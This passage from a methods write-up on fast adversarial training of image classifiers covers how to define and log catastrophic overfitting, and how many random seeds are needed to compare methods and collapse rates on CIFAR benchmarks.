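The two scores also come from different attacks, which used ten steps on the validation images and fifty on the test images. Pan's results do not include a PGD-10 score on test images for this run. Gradient masking could explain the gap without any memorisation, because ten steps might fail on test images too, just as fifty steps missed many perturbations that AutoAttack found. The high cosine counts against the usual form of masking, in which the two attacks point in different directions, but attacks can also fail when they point in the same direction.

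The benchmark contains what looks like a similar run, with all scores measured on test images. ELLE, a method that penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If two of its three runs scored alike, the published means and standard deviations imply the following results:

| ELLE on CIFAR-10, inferred | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
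|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar runs | 73% | 53% | 52% | 47% |
| Third run | 88% | 47% | 37% | 3% |

The third run would also have passed a PGD-10 check on test images, so a network can show this pattern without memorising a validation set. This does not prove that masking caused Pan's second case. Running PGD-10 on the test images and AutoAttack on the validation images would distinguish between the explanations. If masking is the cause, an experimenter can catch such failures by running AutoAttack on the selected checkpoint with held-out images.

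### Choosing thresholds for a collapse

A count of collapsed runs needs a definition of collapse that others can apply to the same logs. Under Pan's definition, introduced earlier, a run collapses if its PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while its FGSM accuracy remains above 30% throughout. The 30-point threshold excludes robust overfitting, which is gradual. The 10% limit excludes drops that training soon reverses. The FGSM threshold excludes networks that have stopped learning, such as a constant classifier, which would score about 10% under both attacks on CIFAR-10.

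These thresholds fail where accuracy is low to begin with. The next table shows accuracy on test images for runs at 16/255 that Zhao and colleagues classify as collapsed.

| Method and dataset | Best PGD-10 | Final PGD-10 | Final FGSM | Final AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign, CIFAR-10 | 33.12% | 0.00% | 69.51% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-MEP, CIFAR-10 | 28.66% | 13.13% | 71.19% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS, CIFAR-10 | 26.01% | 0.00% | 76.62% | 0.00% |
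| FGSM-RS, CIFAR-100 | 11.74% | 0.00% | 47.41% | 0.00% |

Only GradAlign starts with enough robust accuracy to fall by 30 points, and it would have to lose nearly all of it in one epoch. FGSM-MEP also ends above the 10% limit under PGD-10, with 13.13% accuracy, although its accuracy under AutoAttack is zero.

The definition may not fit all of Pan's counts. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, no method in the benchmark averages more than 32.64% accuracy under PGD-10, which leaves little room for a 30-point drop, so the nine collapses on that dataset probably come from a looser rule. The definition can also miss a collapse spread over two epochs, because the drop in each can be less than 30 points, or one in the last three epochs, because too few epochs remain to confirm it.

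A relative rule would apply to more datasets and budgets. An experimenter could flag a run if PGD-10 accuracy falls below half its previous best within three epochs while FGSM accuracy does not fall. All four runs in the table end below half their best score, though FGSM-MEP only narrowly, at 46%. Healthy runs in Pan's experiments dipped by at most 6.5 points, so they probably wouldn't trigger the rule. The rule still needs testing on healthy runs with other methods. AutoAttack on the last checkpoint should settle doubtful cases.

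Some collapses end before a per-epoch log can record them. Li and colleagues tested robust accuracy every ten batches during the last five epochs of a 30-epoch FGSM-RS run that seemed healthy, and found that it dropped suddenly and then recovered within a few batches. In another run, it dropped at about epoch 26 and never recovered. They concluded that the random start works mainly by helping training recover from collapses, not by preventing them.

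They tested this idea by removing the random start and switching to PGD training for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped. The run collapsed several times but recovered each time. Researchers who measure temporary collapses should count them separately from lasting ones, because a last checkpoint saved during a temporary collapse gives a misleadingly low score.

For methods that rescue a run, rescues should also be counted separately from collapses. Pan reports no collapses with the reset to averaged weights, but one of the four CIFAR-10 seeds needed several resets. A successful reset restores robustness before the three further epochs that the definition requires, so the run does not count as collapsed. When Pan repeated this run with a threshold of ten points instead of eight, the reset came only one epoch later, but AutoAttack accuracy ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

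### What the proposed causes add to the log

Researchers disagree about why networks collapse, but their explanations all give reasons to log one-step and multi-step accuracy side by side. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, for instance, attributes collapse to shortcuts that resist one-step attacks without giving real robustness. But Pan found 15-point gaps between the two accuracies in healthy runs, so a gap does not mean that collapse is coming.

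He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, add a useful measurement. They argue that the network learns to read the label from the perturbation itself. To test this, they gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network predicted it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y_random))

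A healthy network should predict the random label less than 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, because the perturbation pushes the prediction away from that label. After the collapse, the rate rose over further epochs to about 40% at 8/255 and above 90% at 16/255.

This measurement can distinguish between two accounts of what happens to the training attack. Pan describes the attack as having no effect after a collapse, so the network effectively trains on clean images. If so, FGSM accuracy should roughly equal clean accuracy. But in a network that had collapsed at 8/255, He and colleagues measured 99.3% accuracy under FGSM and 75.9% on clean images, so the perturbation was helping the network. The two groups may have observed different stages, since Pan concentrated on the batches around the collapse. Logging clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy and the random-label rate for many epochs after the collapse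 would show whether one stage leads to the other.

He et al. also found that multi-step training can collapse. At a budget of 16/255, adding steps did not prevent collapse when each step was 12/255 or larger. The PGD reference therefore needs the same log as the fast methods.

Zhao and colleagues compare collapse to a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger pattern) and trace collapse to weights that lie far from the average of their layer. To test this, an experimenter should log the largest such deviation in each layer. They also found that one epoch of fine-tuning on clean images could restore robustness, but the collapse tended to return, so a log should list every collapse, not just the first.

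If the drift explanation is right, the log should include the averaged weights and a direct measure of robustness. Pan tried continuously pulling the weights towards their average, with a trigger based on the difference between the network's outputs on clean and altered images. The trigger missed a slow collapse in one of five seeds, which ended at 7.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. Per-epoch statistics on the variability of the curves gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs. Predicting a collapse requires measurements every few dozen batches, but per-epoch curves are enough to report a lasting one.

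### What to report

A comparison of methods should give the following for every method, including the PGD reference.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Share of runs collapsed | number collapsed and number run, with the definition used, separately for raw and averaged weights |
| Epoch of collapse | one value for each run and each set of weights |
| Selected checkpoint | its epoch, whether it uses raw or averaged weights, and whether it comes before or after a collapse |
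| Last checkpoint | clean and AutoAttack accuracy for both sets of weights |
| Learning curves | clean, FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images after every epoch, for both sets of weights |
| Interventions | the rule for stopping, resetting or retraining, and when it was triggered |

The number of runs has to accompany the share, because zero collapses in three or four runs is weak evidence of stability.

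For plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, the entry could read: "Raw weights collapsed in 3 of 3 runs, at epochs 19 to 21; averaged weights at the selected epoch scored 37.28% under AutoAttack." This example takes the collapse count from Pan's reruns and the score from the benchmark. A proper entry would take both from the same runs and add the last-checkpoint scores. If a table of best and final scores, like that of Zhao and colleagues, also listed each run's collapse epoch, readers could tell whether a best score came from a finished or an undertrained network.

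The extra logging requires little computation. Testing a second set of weights on 1,000 held-out images adds about 10% to the computation of FGSM training, and AutoAttack is relatively quick on a collapsed network because it succeeds on most images early. The monitoring code should use its own random number generator so that the extra measurements don't change which seeds collapse.

An experimenter who uses early stopping should apply the same rule to every method and label the resulting scores as early-stopped. The rule should measure accuracy on enough held-out images to be reliable. At 40% accuracy, an estimate from a single batch of 128 images has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. One batch is therefore enough to detect a fall to zero, but a rule that reacts to drops of five or ten points would sometimes stop a healthy run.

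## How many random seeds are needed, and what should be averaged?

The number of seeds needed depends on the claim. For two stable one-step methods on CIFAR-10, four seeds each are usually enough to detect a lead of 0.5 points, but detecting a lead of 0.2 points takes about thirteen each. Showing that a method collapses in fewer than one run in ten takes at least 29 runs.

### Where the variation comes from

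Robust accuracy can change for three reasons even if the method and recipe stay the same. Training with another seed produces a different network. The same network would score differently on another set of test images. An attack that starts from random points may find a perturbation in one attempt and miss it in the next.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several of these sources separately on five tasks, including ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They changed each source's seed 200 times while holding the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the order of the training data. Repeating the search for good settings, such as the learning rate, added as much variance on average as changing the initial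 weights.

Fixing the seed does not remove all randomness. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that exact repeatability is often impractical on graphics cards and recommends planning for variation between seeds instead. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* cites experiments in which changing a single bit of the initial weights produced as much disagreement between networks as changing the whole seed. Giving two methods the same seed therefore does little to make their runs comparable.

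Attacking one saved network several times from different starting points shows how much of the variation in scores comes from the attack. An experimenter can remove this variation by fixing the starting points, as Pan did when tracking which images a network stopped classifying correctly under attack from one checkpoint to the next. Averaging the scores from repeated attacks gives a steadier result. If an image counts as correct only when it survives every attempt, as with restarts, the comparison is fair only if every method faces the same number of attempts.

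### What more seeds cannot average out

The ± in most results tables is the standard deviation over seeds, with every network tested on the same images. It doesn't show how far the average would move on other images. To separate the two, let pᵢ be the share of a method's runs that classify test image i correctly under the attack. If the method's average accuracy is a, the sampling variance of one network's score on n images splits into two parts:

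a(1 − a)/n = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n + variance of pᵢ/n

The first part comes from images that some runs get right and others get wrong, so it differs between runs and shrinks as the number of seeds grows. The second part comes from how many easy and hard images the test set happens to contain. Every run uses the same test images, so adding seeds doesn't reduce it.

The first part can account for nearly all the spread between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports 60,000 ordinary training runs of 64 epochs each on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.149 points, and the first part alone predicts 0.145. The estimated variance in accuracy on unlimited new images was about one-twentieth of the variance on the test set. With only four epochs of training, though, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, while the first part predicted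 only 0.22, so undertrained networks differ in quality.

This calculation can be done roughly for robust accuracy. At 50% accuracy on 10,000 images, the total sampling error is 0.5 points. If two runs of a method are as closely correlated on individual images as Pan's healthy networks were (0.82), the part that differs between runs is 0.21 points and the part they share is 0.45. Eight methods in the FastAT Benchmark score above 49% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and their pooled standard deviation over seeds is 0.15 points. This is no more than the 0.21 points expected from sampling error alone, so there is no sign that some seeds of these methods give truly more robust networks than others.

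LIET's 49.99 ± 0.15% looks more precise than it is. Averaging three seeds reduces the error due to training to 0.09 points, but the error due to the choice of test images is still about 0.45 points.

Tuning creates a similar limit. If all k runs share settings from one search, luck in that search affects every run. Bouthillier and colleagues write the variance of the average as

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · V

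where V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation that the shared choices create. As k grows, the variance approaches ρV instead of zero. With ρ = 0.2, even a thousand runs are worth no more than five independent ones.

Repeating the search for every run would remove this limit, but in Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments it took 1,070 hours for 100 runs, compared with 21 hours when all runs shared one search. Sharing one search worked much better when the seed changed everything else. When the seed changed only the initial weights, 100 runs were at best as informative as two fully independent ones. In a comparison of fast methods, each seed should therefore also change the data order, the augmentation and the choice of held-out images.

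Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend redrawing the test set for each run. This would reduce the error that all runs share, but the scores could no longer be compared with published results on the standard CIFAR-10 test set. Most authors will prefer to keep the standard test images and compare methods image by image.

### Comparing methods image by image

An easy test set raises both methods' scores, so much of the shared error cancels when they face the same images. Suppose network A alone is right on 460 of 10,000 images and network B alone on 440. The other 9,100 images, which both get right or both get wrong, do not affect the comparison. In general, with b images that only A gets right and c that only B gets right:

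lead = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here A leads by 0.20 points with a standard error of 0.30. If the two networks had been evaluated on different test sets, the standard error would have been 0.71 points. Pairing the images improves precision as much as making the test set more than five times as large, and it requires only a record of which images each network classified correctly.

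With several seeds, the experimenter can calculate the share of each method's runs that classify each test image correctly, then subtract one method's share from the other's. The mean of these differences is the first method's lead, and their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of test images, is the lead's standard error. This standard error accounts for the choice of test images but not for real differences in quality between runs. To include both, the experimenter can resample the images and the runs thousands of times and recalculate the lead each time, although three runs are too few for this to work well.

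Some of the error remains however many seeds there are, because one method may be better on certain kinds of image. The stored answers also reveal how much. Let d_AB be the share of images on which a run of A and a run of B disagree, and d_AA and d_BB the same shares for two runs of one method. The variance that remains is

[d_AB − (d_AA + d_BB)/2] / n

Even with many seeds, the finite test set still contributes to the standard error of the difference between two methods. With 10,000 test images, this contribution is about 0.17 points if runs of different methods disagree on 9% of the images and runs of the same method disagree on 6%. Papers on fast training rarely publish results for each image, so readers can usually calculate only the part of the standard error that comes from seeds.

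### What the averages for ELLE and FGSM-RS describe

In the FastAT Benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, ELLE has the lowest average accuracy under AutoAttack, at 32.46 ± 25.27%. This is consistent with two normal runs and one collapsed run. If two of three runs have the same score, they lie s/√3 from the mean, where s is the standard deviation, and the third lies 2s/√3 away on the other side. For ELLE, s/√3 is 14.59 points, which would put the two matching runs at 47.05% and the third at 3.28%.

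This conclusion does not require the two runs to be exactly equal. No method in the benchmark averages more than 50.49%, so an ELLE run above 51% is unlikely. If no run exceeds 51%, the lowest must be between 3.3% and 3.7%, and the other two between 42.7% and 51%. This is still an inference, because Pan and Yao report only means and standard deviations, but their released per-seed results could confirm it.

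ELLE scores 39.77 ± 12.77% under CR Attack. The same calculation gives 47.14% for the pair, almost exactly the AutoAttack figure, and 25.02% for the third run. The two attacks therefore give similar results for the pair but differ by about 22 points on the third run, which collapsed.

ELLE's average of 32.46% is nearly 15 points below two of its runs and 29 points above the third. Ranking by the average puts ELLE below plain FGSM, at 37.28%, although two of its three runs would place it close to N-FGSM. The median, 47%, represents those two runs but doesn't show that the third collapsed.

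A conventional 95% interval for the mean runs from −30% to 95%, which includes impossible values because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that violating such assumptions can make the estimated error rates of a test inaccurate. A more useful description splits the average in two:

average = (1 − q) · healthy score + q · collapsed score

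where q is the share of runs that collapse. The average is the right number for someone who trains once and deploys the network without checking it. But one collapse in three runs is compatible with a q anywhere from 1% to 91%, which puts ELLE's long-run average between 7% and 47%. Reporting "one of three runs collapsed, and the other two averaged 47%" gives the reader both parts.

FGSM-RS, at 43.09 ± 5.33%, also varies much more than the stable methods, but none of its tested networks had lost its robustness, because with this mean and standard deviation no run can have scored below 36.94%. Several sets of scores fit these figures, including about 38%, 43% and 48%. The table shows the set with two equal high scores, next to the averages for plain FGSM.

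| CIFAR-10 | Two similar FGSM-RS runs, inferred | Third FGSM-RS run, inferred | Plain FGSM, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.3% | 72.3% | 69.17% |
| PGD-10 | 52.1% | 43.3% | 42.99% |
| PGD-50 | 51.3% | 42.1% | 42.49% |
| AutoAttack | 46.2% | 36.9% | 37.28% |

The third run would be close to plain FGSM on every measure. Plain FGSM's scores come from averaged weights that remained usable after training collapsed, so the same thing may have happened in one FGSM-RS run. If so, the 43.09% figure combines two completed runs with one that effectively stopped early.

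### Can three seeds separate LIET from NuAT?

NuAT leads LIET by 0.11 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with 50.10 ± 0.18% against 49.99 ± 0.15%. For two methods with k₁ and k₂ seeds and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, a 95% interval for the lead is

lead ± t · √(s₁²/k₁ + s₂²/k₂)

The multiplier t is 1.96 with many seeds but about 2.8 with three seeds per method, because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The square root is 0.135 points, so the interval runs from −0.27 to +0.49 points, and either method could be ahead.

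Three seeds give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.15 points from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.08 to 0.94. Pooling the standard deviations of the eight methods above 49% gives a better estimate, provided their scores vary by similar amounts. The interval for the difference in scores then narrows to between −0.16 and +0.38, which still includes zero.

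*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests choosing the number of seeds by running about ten as a pilot, estimating the standard deviation s of the difference between methods, and deciding on the smallest lead Δ worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is

seeds per method ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) · s/Δ)²

plus about two more when the number is small. With the published spreads of LIET and NuAT, s is 0.23 points.

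| True lead | Seeds per method |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 |
| 0.3 points | 7 |
| 0.2 points | 13 |
| 0.1 points | 45 |

Detecting a true lead of 0.11 points would take about 38 seeds per method, or 58 GPU hours of training at the benchmark's speeds. Even then, the result would show only which method does better on these 10,000 test images. For a lead this small, it makes more sense to report a tie and choose between the methods on clean accuracy, time or stability.

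Comparing single runs is unreliable. Picard trained 500 networks on CIFAR-10 without an attack and found that the seed alone could explain a difference of 0.5 points, even between seeds that were neither especially good nor bad. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, comparing one run of each method produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter.

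One proposal is to estimate the probability that a new run of method A beats a new run of method B. A is called better if the data rule out a probability of 50% and are compatible with one above 75%. In simulations with 50 runs, this test declared a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. Requiring the difference in average performance to exceed a fixed threshold missed about 90%, because the threshold was nearly two standard deviations of a single run and didn't shrink as the number of runs grew.

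The proposal needs more than three seeds. If two methods are equally good and the experimenter compares their runs in pairs, a given method has a one in eight chance of winning all three pairs by luck. With five pairs, the chance of winning them all is one in 32.

### How large is the guarded method's gain?

Pan uses the term "guard" for the rule that resets the weights to their running average. With the guard, the method scored 50.19%, 50.40%, 50.61% and 50.60% on four CIFAR-10 seeds, an average of 50.45 ± 0.20%. The table applies the interval formula to this method and its closest competitors. The intervals cover variation between runs but not between sets of test images.

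| Comparison under AutoAttack | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded method over LIET, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.12 to 0.80 |
| Guarded method over NuAT, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.73 |
| Guarded method over PGD-AT-WA, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 | −0.15 to 0.65 |

The guarded runs' lead over LIET does not depend on the scores being normally distributed. Given LIET's mean and standard deviation, none of its three runs could have scored above about 50.17%, so the lowest guarded run beat all of them. If the methods were equally good, all four guarded runs would rank above all three LIET runs one time in 35.

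Pan describes LIET as the strongest published fast method, but NuAT scores higher on CIFAR-10. The interval for the guarded method's lead over NuAT just includes zero. Pooling the spreads of the guarded method and the eight methods that score above 49% narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.61. The lead is plausible, but whether the interval includes zero depends on how the analyst estimates the spread.

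On CIFAR-100, the guarded method's four runs scored 27.20%, 27.13%, 27.13% and 27.13%, so three of them classified exactly the same number of test images correctly. This agreement is probably a coincidence, because the standard deviation was 0.14 points in one neighbouring setting and 0.39 points in another. Future runs are likely to have a wider spread than the reported ±0.04 points.

Test-set error makes all three intervals wider. If the guarded method and LIET disagree on individual images as in the 9% and 6% example, the standard error of the 0.46-point lead rises from 0.13 to 0.22 points. The lead is then about twice its standard error, which is borderline.

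The comparison is also uncertain because the baseline scores come from the benchmark, not from Pan's own runs. A small difference in code or hardware could shift all the runs from one source in the same direction, and comparing seeds from that source would not reveal the shift. Retraining LIET with four seeds alongside the guarded method would take 2.9 GPU hours.

### How many clean runs rule out collapse?

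If each run collapses with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no collapse in k runs is (1 − q)ᵏ. The largest rate still compatible with k clean runs, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − q)ᵏ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

For the guarded method's four runs on CIFAR-10, this gives 53%, as Pan acknowledges. A method that collapses in half its runs would still complete four runs without a collapse one time in 16.

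| Runs, none collapsed | Highest compatible collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% |
| 4 | 52.7% |
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |

Lowering the upper limit on the collapse rate below 10% takes 29 clean runs, since 28 leave it at 10.1%. Each run of the guarded method takes 1.05 hours in Pan's timings, so 29 would take about 30 hours. All 29 have to use the same method, dataset, attack budget and recipe, because each of these can change the collapse rate. For example, clean runs on CIFAR-100 do not count towards the limit for CIFAR-10.

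Comparing two collapse rates also takes more than a few runs. Pan's base method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the guard and in none of four with it. If the guard had no effect, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur 21% of the time. With ten runs each, a split of five collapses to none would occur less than 2% of the time.

The results for individual seeds weaken the comparison further. Seeds 1 and 2 both collapsed without the guard. With the guard, seed 2 recovered after resets, but seed 1 finished at 50.40% without any resets, so the guard cannot have saved that run. The two runs with seed 1 probably used different random numbers because their code differed.

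Seed 1 without the guard was also the run whose accuracy on held-out images stayed high throughout, so the guard would not have detected the collapse. The guard therefore activated in only one of the four final runs, and a collapse like seed 1's could still go undetected.

### Dropped seeds and best seeds

Two of the four runs of Pan's base method without the guard failed. This example shows how much leaving out failed runs can change a result.

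| What the author reports | AutoAttack accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| All four runs | 29.1% |
| The two runs that did not collapse | 50.67% |
| Guarded method, all four runs | 50.45% |
| PGD-AT-WA, from the benchmark | 50.49% |

Dropping the collapsed seeds raises the unguarded method's average by 21.6 points and puts it ahead of both the guarded method and multi-step training. A reader would conclude that the guard slightly lowers robustness. Pan avoids this by reporting the average both with and without those seeds.

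Reporting only the best seed also hides collapses. If a method collapses in half its runs, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four seeds survives, and its score looks like that of a dependable method. Reporting the best seed inflates a stable method's score much less. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of three seeds averages 0.17 points above the mean, and the best of ten averages 0.31 points above it. That is still more than the gap between LIET and NuAT.

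One could reasonably object to counting every failure, because a user who notices a collapse can train again with another seed and end up with a network from a surviving run. Reporting only the surviving runs is fair if retraining is part of the stated method and the training time includes the failed runs. With a collapse rate q, the user needs 1/(1 − q) runs on average, or two if half of them collapse. Two full runs of Pan's method take 2.1 hours, about as long as one run of PGD training. Stopping each failed run at the collapse would save some of that time.

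Retraining also works only if the user can tell that a run has collapsed, and held-out PGD-10 accuracy did not detect the collapse for seed 1. Runs have to be discarded using a check that a user could also run, such as AutoAttack on held-out images, rather than test scores, which users do not have.

Researchers should choose the seeds before training and count every run they start, except those that fail for reasons unrelated to the method, such as a power cut. The paper should list these exceptions. The seeds used for the final results should differ from those used to choose the settings. Pan tried several reset thresholds on the seeds that appear in the final results, so those seeds are not a fresh test of the chosen threshold.

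### Dividing a limited amount of compute

In the benchmark, one CIFAR-10 training run takes 1,902 seconds with FGSM-RS and 6,954 seconds with PGD training. A full sweep over eight attack budgets with five seeds each needs 40 runs per method, which would take 21.1 hours for FGSM-RS and 77.3 hours for PGD training, or 98.4 hours in total. The final AutoAttack tests would add to this.

Running equal numbers of seeds is a poor use of that time. PGD training takes up nearly four fifths of it, although its scores barely vary between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.15 points for the benchmark's two versions. FGSM-RS is predictable at budgets where it always works or always collapses. At budgets in between, only some runs collapse, and five seeds give only a rough idea of the collapse rate.

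A better plan starts with one FGSM-RS run at each of the eight budgets, which takes 4.2 hours and shows roughly where collapse begins. Taking this point from earlier work is risky because the sweep by de Jorge and colleagues, which placed it between 8/255 and 10/255, used runs of only 30 epochs. The benchmark's runs last 100 epochs, and its large spread at 8/255 suggests that collapse may already occur there.

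The experimenter then adds seeds until the three budgets around this point have ten each and the other five have two each. PGD training gets two seeds at every budget.

| | Equal plan | Uneven plan |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, three budgets near the first collapse | 15 runs | 30 runs |
| FGSM-RS, other five budgets | 25 runs | 10 runs |
| PGD training, all eight budgets | 40 runs | 16 runs |
| Training time | 98.4 hours | 52.0 hours |

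The uneven plan takes 47% less time and doubles the number of seeds at the budgets where they matter most. Ten runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 26%, compared with 45% for five runs. If all five runs at a budget collapse, they already show a rate of at least 55%, so more runs there would add little.

Two seeds are enough for PGD training only if the runs give similar results. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, two runs rarely differ by more than half a point, so a larger difference is a reason to add seeds. The spread at larger budgets may differ from the spread at 8/255, and even multi-step training can collapse if its steps are large.

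Adding seeds at the budgets where the first run collapsed can bias the estimated collapse rate upwards, because the experimenter chose those budgets for that collapse. Calculating the rate from only the added runs avoids this bias, but discards the first run at each budget. The paper should also state the rule for adding seeds and the number of runs at each budget, so that readers can distinguish two runs without a collapse from ten.

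If the paper claims that FGSM-RS is safe up to a certain budget, the experimenter can increase the number of seeds at that budget from ten to 29. This takes another 10 hours and brings the total to 62 hours, still well below the 98 hours of the equal plan. To test a claim that one stable method beats another by 0.2 points at 8/255, the experimenter could instead run 13 seeds each for LIET and NuAT at that budget alone, which would take 20 hours.
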